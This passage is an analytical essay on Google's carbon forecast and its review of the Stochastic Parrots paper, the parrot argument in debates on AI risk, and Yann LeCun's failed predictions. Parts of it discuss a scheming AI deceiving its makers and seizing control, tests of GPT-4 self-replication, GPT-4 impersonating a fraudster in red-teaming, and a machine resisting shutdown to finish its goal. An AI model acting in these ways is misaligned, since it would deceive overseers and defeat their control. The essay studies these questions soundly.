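In 2022 Patterson and colleagues moved from correcting an old estimate to making a prediction. Their title states without qualification that the carbon footprint of training will plateau and then shrink. In the text, they predict that this will happen "in this decade" if everyone who trains machine learning models adopts four practices: efficient model designs, specialised chips, efficient cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. From this and Google's own records, they concluded that the energy use of machine learning was "not skyrocketing, contrary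 to commonly expressed fears".

Their main evidence from those records was that machine learning used between 10% and 15% of Google's energy in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use rose 26%, from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so if machine learning's share stayed the same, its energy use also rose 26%. More than half of the energy for machine learning went to running finished models for users, which the forecast does not cover.

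The other evidence was a 747-fold fall in emissions over four years for a model of the same quality. But developers have used much of this saving to train larger, better models. The 2021 paper's figures range from 0.14 metric tons for the large Transformer, on ordinary hardware in an average American data centre, to 552 tons for GPT-3, about 4,000 times as much. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that cheaper training may lead more people to train models and so increase energy use.

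Total training emissions are the product of four quantities:

emissions = number of training runs × computation per run × energy per unit of computation × CO2 per unit of energy

The forecast holds if the last two fall faster than the first two rise, with better model designs helping to limit the computation. The 747-fold figure combines a 65-fold improvement in the first two years with an 11-fold improvement in the next two, or about 3.3-fold a year in the later period. VentureBeat, reporting on the 2021 paper, cites a study that found the computation behind the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, or about eightfold a year. If total computation had kept growing at that rate, even 3.3-fold annual savings could not have reduced emissions. The study covered only the largest models in earlier years, so it shows the kind of growth that savings must outpace, but not that the forecast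 failed. Some of the savings are also hard to repeat. A data centre with an overhead factor of 1.10 can cut its energy use by only another 9% by eliminating the overhead completely.

The totals in Google's environmental reports cannot show whether the forecast is correct, because they combine training with search, video, email and the running of finished models. The company's emissions could rise steeply while those from training fell, or the reverse. Figures for the world's data-centre electricity use have the same problem on a larger scale, and they measure energy, not carbon. They are relevant to another reassurance in the 2021 paper, that the "long-feared explosion of datacenter energy usage has not materialized", which was based on a finding that consumption had grown by only 6% from 2010 to 2018. Rapid growth in 2025 or 2026 would not make that finding false, but it would make it a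 poor reason to expect slow growth in future.

A rough calculation suggests that emissions from the largest training runs have grown. GPT-3 took about 15 days on 10,000 chips. If a developer now uses 100,000 chips for 60 days, a plausible size for one of today's largest runs, with the same power per chip and the same overheads as for GPT-3, the run needs about 52,000 megawatt-hours, 40 times as much. On a grid as clean as the one Google used for GLaM in Oklahoma, it emits about 4,600 metric tons, still eight times GPT-3's total. This run is invented, but emissions from actual runs would have to be far lower than this for the biggest models' footprint to be shrinking.

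Even so, the forecast has not failed. Its deadline is the end of the decade, it depends on everyone adopting the four practices, and it covers all training, not just the largest runs. To check it, somebody would need to know how much energy every large developer uses for training each year and where the machines are. The 2022 paper describes its breakdown of Google's consumption as the first from any company of that kind, and its data on GPT-3 came from private communication with OpenAI. An outsider who doubts the forecast is in much the same position as Strubell and colleagues in 2019, who had to estimate from partial information that the developer could later correct. Since nobody can yet say that the forecast has failed, it offers no evidence of whether Google would abandon a reassurance after its premise had proved false.

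### Was the standard unequal?

Google's handling of other papers is better evidence of uneven scrutiny. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters on a review of "sensitive topics" that three employees said had begun in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as race, gender or bias in Google's services. In at least three cases, according to internal messages and interviews, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

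A senior manager told researchers writing about software that recommends videos and other content to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Their draft warned that such software could promote disinformation and unfair results, whereas the published version says that it can promote accurate information and fairness. Another paper showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The researchers removed a discussion of the legal risks after company reviews that ran to more than 100 emails. Simonite reports that Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained that lawyers had played down the problems in a paper on language models. This may have been the same paper, so the two reports may not be independent.

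These edits all favoured Google, but people rarely leak cases in which a reviewer made them tone down an overly positive claim. Reuters could not determine whether the Parrots paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Google declined to comment for the story, although Dean had said that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

The strongest sign that Google treated the Parrots paper unequally is that it didn't settle for a revision. Papers that overlook relevant work are normally revised, and Gebru had asked how to revise hers. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* found the published paper so uncontroversial that it was hard to see why approving it would have troubled Google. But the same post points out that Wired's account seems to come mainly from the side of Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell. Google may also have treated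 the paper harshly for reasons unrelated to its conclusions about language models. Gebru had been in conflict with managers for years over the treatment of women and Black employees. Google told Wired that managers kept their feedback vague partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. Other people suspected a turf war with rival teams that also worked on responsible AI.

Gebru and four of her co-authors worked at Google, so she was not an outside critic and the company could block her paper. It could not block Strubell's, whose claim about energy was more specific and more seriously wrong. Google's researchers answered Strubell in public with measurements, acknowledged her team's "considerable effort" and thanked her for suggestions on their draft. Companies ought to treat mistaken critics this way. The difference between the two cases suggests that Google's conduct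 depended at least partly on whether a critic needed its permission to publish.

To show asymmetric scrutiny directly, an investigator would need Google's internal reviews of papers that had similar gaps but reached conclusions the company liked. Mahoney made a similar comparison by giving referees papers with the same method but opposite results. The 2022 forecast would be a good candidate. Its title omits the condition on which the prediction depends, and its calculations exclude emissions from manufacturing computers, which its authors consider a bigger climate problem than running machine-learning systems. They acknowledge this openly in the text, but the paper does not record whether Google's reviewers raised either point.

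## Using the stochastic-parrot argument to dismiss catastrophic risk

The dispute inside Google made the Stochastic Parrots paper famous, but many people know only the phrase in its title. "Stochastic parrot" has become shorthand for the view that language models produce words without understanding them. Some people take that as a reason not to fear such models, although the paper presents it as a reason to worry.

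### What the authors argued

In the version published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell argued that predicting text teaches a language model how words combine but gives it no access to what they mean. In their view, its output therefore reflects no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader's mind. Readers supply the missing meaning because they form a picture of who wrote a message and what that person wanted, even when nobody wrote it.

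Several of the harms described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" follow from this illusion. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so readers had no hint that it was wrong. The paper also cites work showing that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremist groups could easily fill a message board with such text and make a potential recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people.

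Other harms come from the training data. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The creators of another large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which also removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text picks up its biases, and outsiders can't trace their source if nobody documented the data. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore recommends that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

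These objections to the data would stand even if language models understood every word. So would the warning about privacy, because a model that understands personal details in its training text can still repeat them. The authors cited evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to this. They advised the field to back away from building ever larger models, and asked researchers to imagine how a project might fail before starting it. They also wrote that software designed to imitate people convincingly brings a "risk of extreme harms", by which they meant harms such as stereotyping, the spread of extremist ideology and wrongful arrest, not extinction.

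### The octopus test

The claim that text alone gives no access to meaning came from an earlier paper. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, namely what a speaker uses it to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding is the step from e to i. A system trained only to predict text sees a great many expressions and no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M, however much text it sees. They illustrate this with a story:

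1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation.
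4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. It recognises that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply.
5. A bear chases A. She has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus would now have to connect words to objects and work out something new, and it can't.

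Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice about bears, but that alone does not refute Bender and Koller, who allowed that a system might do well on many tests by picking up regularities in text. They expected such a system to fail eventually, because people keep wanting to say new things and the octopus could not store a reply to all of them.

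Bender and Koller also limited their octopus argument to systems trained only to predict text, which people who later use the argument tend to forget. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from exercises in which people have labelled how two sentences are related. In a second thought experiment, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and must then run a program. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests stating what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to recognise those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. Developers now train chatbots on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the octopus does not represent most current systems well, whether or not it did GPT-2.

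Another concession bears more directly on risk. Researchers had begun training translation software on separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if this software ever became as accurate as ordinary translation software, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. The alternative was that accurate translation does not require understanding. If one difficult task doesn't require understanding, others may not either, including dangerous ones.

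### Keeping the premise and dropping the warning

Someone can borrow selectively from the stochastic-parrot paper by repeating its claim that models don't understand to reassure people, while leaving out its advice and the harms it describes. Clear examples from developers and investors are scarce. The claim is easier to find than the phrase "stochastic parrot", and the speakers in the closest cases describe models in their own words, so they may not have had the paper in mind.

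The nearest example from a developer comes from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. On 19 July 2023, just after Meta announced that it would give away its language model Llama 2, he told BBC radio that warnings of existential threats mostly concerned models that did not yet exist. Taylor (2023), in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*, quotes him calling the models Meta was releasing "quite stupid". He described them as "vast textual databases" that guessed the next word and had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

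Clegg's main point, that Llama 2 was not catastrophic, does not depend on a theory of meaning, and someone can accept it while thinking that a future system might be catastrophic. His technical description was partly wrong, because the models are not databases, but correcting it would hardly change that conclusion. He was selective in how he used the description. Bender and her co-authors had said that a system which guesses words without understanding them needs careful documentation and a plan for misuse. Clegg offered much the same description as part of his case that people could safely have the model, and said "without any fear of contradiction" that it was safer than other freely released ones.

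Martin Casado, an investor at a16z, came closer to the linguistic argument. In *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a language model learns the structure of its training text, which has "nothing to do with underlying meaning". He also argued there against regulating AI differently from other software. He was among the most forceful opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that, according to Fortune (2024), would have required the makers of large models to test them for safety and reduce the risk of catastrophe. After the governor vetoed it, Casado (2024) wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that advocates of common-sense regulation were relieved.

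After setting out how he thought the models worked, Casado added that this did not mean they were "dangerous or not dangerous", so his borrowing is less selective than it looks. He opposed the bill on other grounds, mainly that AI had not been shown to differ in kind from earlier software, and that governments had dealt with the internet by regulating its uses. He could therefore consistently keep his position on regulation even if researchers proved that models grasp meaning. He also agreed that a company selling software that makes phone calls on its own should ensure that it refuses blatantly criminal requests. He did disagree with Bender and her co-authors about size, saying that danger did not correlate with computing power, whereas they thought that larger models brought new kinds of risk.

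Casado's colleague Marc Andreessen relied on a related premise, that AI is not alive and has no goals. In a June 2023 interview, he called the fears "atechnical, ascientific", as Shin reports. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) introduces a podcast in which he explains why AI is "best understood as code". But code can still do damage, as computer viruses do.

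Other people in the industry have set extinction risk aside without making any claim about whether AI models understand language. The investor Vinod Khosla compared "doomers" to conspiracy theorists in tinfoil hats, Fortune (2023) reported. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said such fears distract from "real risks with this technology", Mollman (2023) reported. That is close to the view of Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic-parrots paper. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an investment officer says he worries more about operational and security failures that cost money. The parrot argument is at most one of many reasons for the industry's lack of alarm.

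### The authors' own view of extinction

Bender and her three co-authors also dismiss the risk of extinction. In March 2023, more than a thousand technologists and researchers called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI systems, partly because they feared a superintelligence. Bender and her co-authors responded in a joint statement that the harms of AI were already here and came from the people and companies deploying it. They asked for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and make clear when text or images were synthetic.

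Hanna and Bender took the same position in Scientific American. They compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the fortune-telling toys, but they also said the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House were toothless. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data. Hanna and Bender objected that nobody could test this because the company would not disclose the data.

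So, unlike Clegg, they don't use the argument selectively. They keep the harms attached to it, and their conclusion would make life harder for developers. But their reasoning about extinction has the same gap as any other version of the argument. The fact that a system neither understands text nor reasons would not imply that it cannot contribute to a catastrophe. Someone who applies a strict standard to the industry's reassurances should apply it to this one too.

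### Whether a system must understand to do harm

Something can cause a catastrophe without understanding anything, as smallpox did when it killed hundreds of millions of people. Anyone who argues that AI cannot cause a catastrophe because it does not understand therefore has to explain why AI in particular would need understanding to do so. The answer depends on how the catastrophe is supposed to happen.

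People who misuse a model supply the intention themselves. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Casado for The Cognitive Revolution, had helped OpenAI look for dangerous behaviour in an early version of GPT-4. He asked it to pose as a fraudster and talk someone into revealing personal information. It did so convincingly, and he says the public version kept doing it through several updates. Such a fraud harms its victim whether or not the model has communicative intent. Casado replied that the law should punish the criminal and leave the general tool alone, but this view about responsibility doesn't address what the tool can do.

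Helping somebody make a biological weapon is harder, because the instructions have to be right. If a model's lack of understanding makes it unreliable, that is only partly reassuring. Bender and her co-authors pointed out that someone looking for "dangerous knowledge" could use a model's answers as clues for further searching, without believing them. Their example was tax avoidance, but an expert with a laboratory could check clues about a virus in much the same way.

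Misplaced trust is a different danger, and lack of understanding makes it worse. In the octopus story, the octopus can't help A because it doesn't understand her, and the bear eats her before she notices the deception. The wrongful arrest followed the same pattern on a small scale. A larger case would be a military command that used a language model to summarise reports of incoming missiles. This would be more dangerous if the model was fluent but understood nothing than if it understood the reports.

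In other scenarios the AI acts by itself. Slides that Olle Häggström presented for Informatics Europe describe the claim that language models are irrelevant to existential risk as a common objection. They also reproduce OpenAI's account of outside evaluators' test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. The evaluators concluded that it probably could not yet do so. They based this on what the model could do, and did not have to settle what it understood.

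The parrot argument is strongest against the scenario in which an AI deceives its makers for months and then takes control. Such a system would have to keep track of its situation, predict how people would react and plan several steps ahead. It might do this without understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, but it would almost certainly need some internal representation of the world. If language models only string words together, this scenario is much less likely.

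Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, of which 2 points come from misuse and misplaced trust and 3 from a scheming AI. She is 90% sure that language models are parrots, and thinks that a parrot can't scheme. Her estimate should fall to

2% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.3%

which is less than half of what it was, though most of what remains comes from dangers that the argument never touched. These figures are invented, and the 90% is generous. According to La Vie des idées (2026), it is very hard to establish that a model cannot do something, because the number of possible prompts is practically infinite and a better one may succeed where all the others failed.

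### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can get some evidence about whether a model represents anything by examining its internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position. This is strong evidence that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can build a model of what produced them.

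In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in one of the company's models. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", a word that would rhyme, and the model then wrote a line leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", the line ended in that word. The model still produced one word at a time, but it had selected the last word of the line in advance. That is hard to reconcile with the description in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* of a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms".

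The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that it represented Texas as an intermediate step, and when they replaced this with the representation of California, it answered Sacramento. This suggests that the model was using the intermediate step and had not simply memorised a reply.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that the models understand. Labenz put a similar finding to Casado in 2024. Anthropic had isolated millions of concepts inside a model, and turning up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about little else. Casado answered that this was structure, which is "very different than meaning". He argued that people simplify the world into concepts such as "tree" when they write, so a model that compresses their writing will recover those concepts. But people leave much of the world out of their writing,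 he said, and no model can recover that part from the text.

One good reason for caution about the Othello result is that a list of moves fixes the position of every piece, whereas no description of a forest fixes the position of every leaf. Bender and Koller also anticipated this kind of evidence. They granted that a model's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but denied that this was enough to build a coconut catapult. They had reason to be wary of impressive results. BERT, an early Google language model, had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but fell to chance when researchers removed the verbal clues it relied on.

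But Casado's distinction makes his view almost impossible to disprove, because if everything found inside a model counts as structure, no experiment of this kind could reveal meaning. For it to be testable, he would have to say what finding would change his mind, as Bender and Koller did when they named tasks that a system without meaning should fail. His distinction also gives little reason to worry less about risk, because a structure that lets a model choose a goal and work towards it can matter whether or not it counts as understanding.

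Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is far from deceiving a company for months, and the experiments neither show that any model can sustain such a deception nor rule it out. Anthropic's researchers said that their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, so failing to find a longer plan would not show that there was none.

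## Yann LeCun's claims about what language models cannot do

Like Bender and Koller, Yann LeCun doubts that a machine can become intelligent from text alone, but his reason is that he thinks text holds too little information about the physical world. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research on neural networks. He has backed his view with specific predictions about what language models would never do, and some of them have failed. He still holds that AI does not threaten humanity's survival.

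LeCun made most of the predictions as chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he left in late 2025 after roughly 12 years, and his new company, AMI Labs, is betting $1.03 billion against language models. He now has a financial interest in language models proving to be a dead end, but he doubted them years before the company existed, so that interest can't be the source of his opinion.

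### Before ChatGPT

LeCun may once have been more hopeful about language models. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus recalls collecting examples of GPT-2's mistakes in autumn 2019 and blaming them on the lack of a world model, an internal model of how events unfold. By his account, LeCun answered that the mistakes only concerned arithmetic, which nobody had trained the system to do, and later accused him of fighting a "rear-guard battle". Marcus complained that more than three years afterwards, LeCun was making the same criticisms as if he had never disagreed.

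This account gives one side of a long quarrel and comes from someone who wanted credit for being right first. Other statements narrow down when LeCun could have changed his mind. In a Facebook post in October 2020, he compared building intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-flying aeroplanes to reach the Moon. ChatGPT came out two years later, so its success did not prompt the criticism.

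In a January 2022 episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Fridman asked Yann LeCun about critics who say that a system which fills in missing words is doing "just statistics". LeCun called such discussions "kind of pointless", because intelligence may itself be a particular kind of statistics. He was defending learning by prediction in general, which he called the best available approach. He hoped to make it work on video by having a machine watch a clip and predict what came next. Later in the conversation, he said that nobody could make a machine intelligent purely from text.

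These positions are compatible, because someone can think that systems should learn by prediction but should predict something other than text. They also separate LeCun from people who dismiss language models as mere statistics, since his case depends on what text leaves out.

### The object on the table

LeCun gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, everybody knows that the object will move too, but he believed no text in the world explained this. He said that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

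The prediction has failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, cited it in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as an example of a sceptic proved wrong, and wrote that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year after the prediction. GPT-4 is an imperfect test because OpenAI built it to accept images as well as text, so it may have learned about tables from pictures. But current text-only models also answer the question correctly, as anyone with access to one can check.

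A correct answer to this one question now proves little, because transcripts of the interview are online and a model may have been trained on LeCun's own explanation. A fairer test would vary the scene, with questions about what happens to a ball on the table, to a plate if somebody yanks the tablecloth, or to a cup if the table stops suddenly. Correct answers would show that the model had learned something general about objects, and wrong answers would show that the weakness is real even though LeCun picked a bad example of it.

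His reasoning also had a gap, since a model might work out that objects move with tables from many sentences about trays, trains and spilled coffee, even if no sentence stated it. Fridman raised this when they spoke again on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. He said that people joke about knocking things over, and that a reader could piece together from enough such jokes that cups fall and mugs break. LeCun replied that "most" of what people learn about the world as babies is not present in text. This claim is more careful than the one about GPT 5000, and a single correct answer cannot refute it.

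He supported it with a calculation. A large language model at that time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, at roughly two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

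By this measure the child has taken in nearly 60 times as much data as the model. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so each byte carries more information. LeCun agreed, but said compression also removes the repetition that lets a system learn structure by prediction.

LeCun's own research suggests that the comparison may overstate the child's advantage over the language model. Most of the bytes reaching a child's eye describe details such as the flutter of individual leaves, which nobody can predict or needs to. LeCun wants machines to discard such detail and predict only an abstract summary of a scene. If a good learner discards most of the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, the child's real advantage is smaller than 60 to 1, though nobody knows by how much.

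### Thinking before answering

In the March 2024 interview, LeCun listed four things that intelligent beings can do: understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He said language models could do none of them, or only "in a very primitive way".

He had a precise argument about reasoning. A language model performs about the same amount of computation for every token, so

computation spent on an answer = computation per token × number of tokens

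A hard question with a one-word answer therefore gets no more computation than an easy one, whereas a person would stop and think. LeCun expected developers to fix this. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that over the next few years many systems would be able to plan an answer before giving it, but that their design would be "extremely different" from that of language models that produce each token from the ones before. The new systems would search for a good answer among abstract representations and put it into words only at the end.

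The first half of this forecast came true within months, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The second half has been a poor prediction. Developers increased the second of the two factors in his formula by training models to write thousands of tokens of working before they answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described how to do this when it released its model R1 in January 2025. In one experiment, its researchers took an ordinary language model and used automatic checks to reward it for correct answers in the right format. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning to copy. Its average score on problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model still produced one token at a time, so a new way of training an existing design had achieved much of what LeCun thought would need a different design.

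LeCun gives his current position in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with a Google executive (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that a "pure LLM" (large language model) does no searching, and that systems which produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He had already described that method to Fridman in 2024 as a wasteful way of searching, so he didn't invent the category afterwards to save a failed claim.

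The distinction still doesn't cover DeepSeek's experiment, in which the model could write a single line of reasoning with no second network choosing among candidates. It also narrows his claims. If they apply only to models trained on text alone and run without any search, they describe few of the products that companies now sell. A system that combines a language model with search, tools and automatic checks may be dangerous or safe, and the limits of one component are not enough to determine which.

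### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known technical argument holds that language models must fail on long answers. On a slide for a debate at New York University in March 2023, he called them "doomed" and the problem not fixable. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable at the end is then

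P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 tokens, P is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. The model would have an even chance of going wrong within 69 tokens, which is less than a paragraph. Language models were already writing pages of sensible prose when LeCun showed the slide, so either e was far below 1% or the formula was missing something.

LeCun's argument makes two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" when he explained the argument to Fridman. A model might instead make no errors on nine subjects out of ten and get 10% of tokens wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of its 1,000-token answers would contain no errors, because the errors are all in one subject.

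The second assumption is that errors are permanent. A person solving an equation may write a wrong line, notice it and cross it out, and a language model can do the same if it has room to check its work. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, and those it misses are still independent, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The table shows the result for an error rate of 1%.

| Errors repaired | P after 1,000 tokens | P after 100,000 tokens |
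|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Repairing 99% of errors makes the 1,000-token answer far more reliable. But LeCun can point to the last column, where the same model is as unreliable over 100,000 tokens as the original was over 1,000. Agents working on long tasks can easily produce that much text. Repair multiplies the length a model can manage, but reliability still falls with length unless the repair rate rises as tasks get longer.

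He can also argue that it should be hard for a model to recover from errors, because it learns mainly from finished human writing, from which the mistakes have usually been removed. Its training data contains few examples of someone recovering from an error, and even fewer of recovery from the odd errors that only language models make. After one of those errors, the model is continuing a text unlike anything in its training, which makes another error more likely.

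Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To measure whether models could carry out a long task, separately from whether they could plan it, the researchers supplied the plan and all the facts. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they told it which words to look up, and it had to add the matching numbers to a running total. Even models that were almost perfect on a single turn got worse as the turns went on.

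When the researchers then put more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, even the larger models. This confirms the mechanism behind LeCun's worry. His formula assumes that errors are independent, but here earlier errors made later ones more likely, which makes the problem worse than the formula implies. Reasoning models, however, were largely unaffected, and the best of them carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The study also found that where single-step accuracy is already high, small gains in it greatly lengthen the task a model can complete. This also follows from the formula, since n can double at the same P if e falls by half.

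Results on real tasks give the formula some support. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, examined how AI agents performed on a set of research and programming tasks. He found that their results fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. At that constant rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. This is LeCun's exponential decline, measured in minutes instead of tokens. But the half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, differs between agents and has been longer for newer ones. Ord cautioned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

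Meyerson and colleagues went furthest in the other direction, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The researchers split the puzzle into single moves, asked a language model for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it led the others by enough votes. The system made every move correctly, mostly because of the voting and because the researchers told the model what strategy to follow. Few real tasks can be divided so neatly into steps that software can put to a vote.

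LeCun was right that small errors can ruin long tasks, but wrong that fixing this would require abandoning language models, at least for tasks where a model or the software around it can recognise a mistake.

### What remains open

His recent claims are mostly about the physical world. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that language models do well at predictable tasks such as coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). Two years earlier he had said that the models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". He conceded a good deal in the new statement, although he had always thought that mathematics would be easier for computers than housework.

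The evidence LeCun cites for the remaining gap is strong. He said in Seoul that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Companies such as Waymo carry passengers without a driver, but only in areas they have chosen and prepared for, and they have needed far more driving data than any teenager. LeCun made the same comparison in 2022, and it has held up better than his example of the table.

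It shows that current machines lack something, but not what they lack. LeCun's answer is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Such a system learns to predict an abstract representation of a hidden part of a video from the visible part, ignoring details such as carpet texture. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a 2025 paper on one version, V-JEPA 2. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, although it had no data from either laboratory.

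This is good evidence that a machine can learn useful physics from video, but it doesn't show that language models can't contribute to the same work. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot controller built from a model trained on text and images from the web. In situations absent from its robot training data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier controller without that background. LeCun told Fridman that adding images to a language model was "cheating", because it used language as a crutch for poor vision. Even if that is true of RT-2, its much higher success rate indicates that language helped.

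Nobody has yet shown whether this approach will lead to machines with ordinary physical common sense, or whether LeCun's will. He never said that language models were useless or would stop improving. In May 2025 he said, as quoted by Language Log, that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". The word "just" matters because developers have since added reinforcement learning, tools and images. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he still considered language models a dead end.

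### His conclusion about risk

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would soon threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S." Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun held almost the same opinion two years later, even though he also discussed recent incidents with rogue AI.

Whether LeCun's failed claims should have changed this conclusion depends on which of them supported it. He has two main technical reasons for it. The first is that language models are not the route to human-level AI, so the dangerous machines are still a long way off. The second is that engineers will be able to make those machines obey fixed objectives when they arrive.

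All three of the failed claims supported the first ground. LeCun used the table example to argue that text could never teach common sense, the forecast about blueprints to argue that reasoning would need a new design, and the error formula to argue that long tasks were out of reach. He also used this ground to reassure people. In May 2024, after a safety researcher left OpenAI and called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than humans, LeCun replied that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

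His forecasts for human-level AI became shorter in the same year. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that getting all the pieces to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". In a talk that October he said that it would take years, if not a decade. He didn't attribute the change to any failed claim, and the two remarks may have been less exact than they sound. But his reassurance rested partly on human-level AI being far off, and he called the threat "complete B.S." in the same month that he gave the shorter estimate.

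LeCun had other reasons not to worry about AI, some of them older than all these claims. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that AI would have no urge to dominate, because evolution gave that urge to some animals and nobody needs to build it into a machine. LeCun repeated the argument to Fridman, pointing out that orangutans are nearly as clever as people but are solitary and lack the urge. This argument doesn't depend on what a model can learn from text, so it would be unfair to expect him to abandon it because a chatbot understands tables.

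The argument can also be disputed for other reasons. In a public exchange on Facebook soon after the 2019 article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine given the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even without an instinct for survival, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. His argument then depends mainly on the safeguards, and so on his second ground.

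### Machines with fixed objectives

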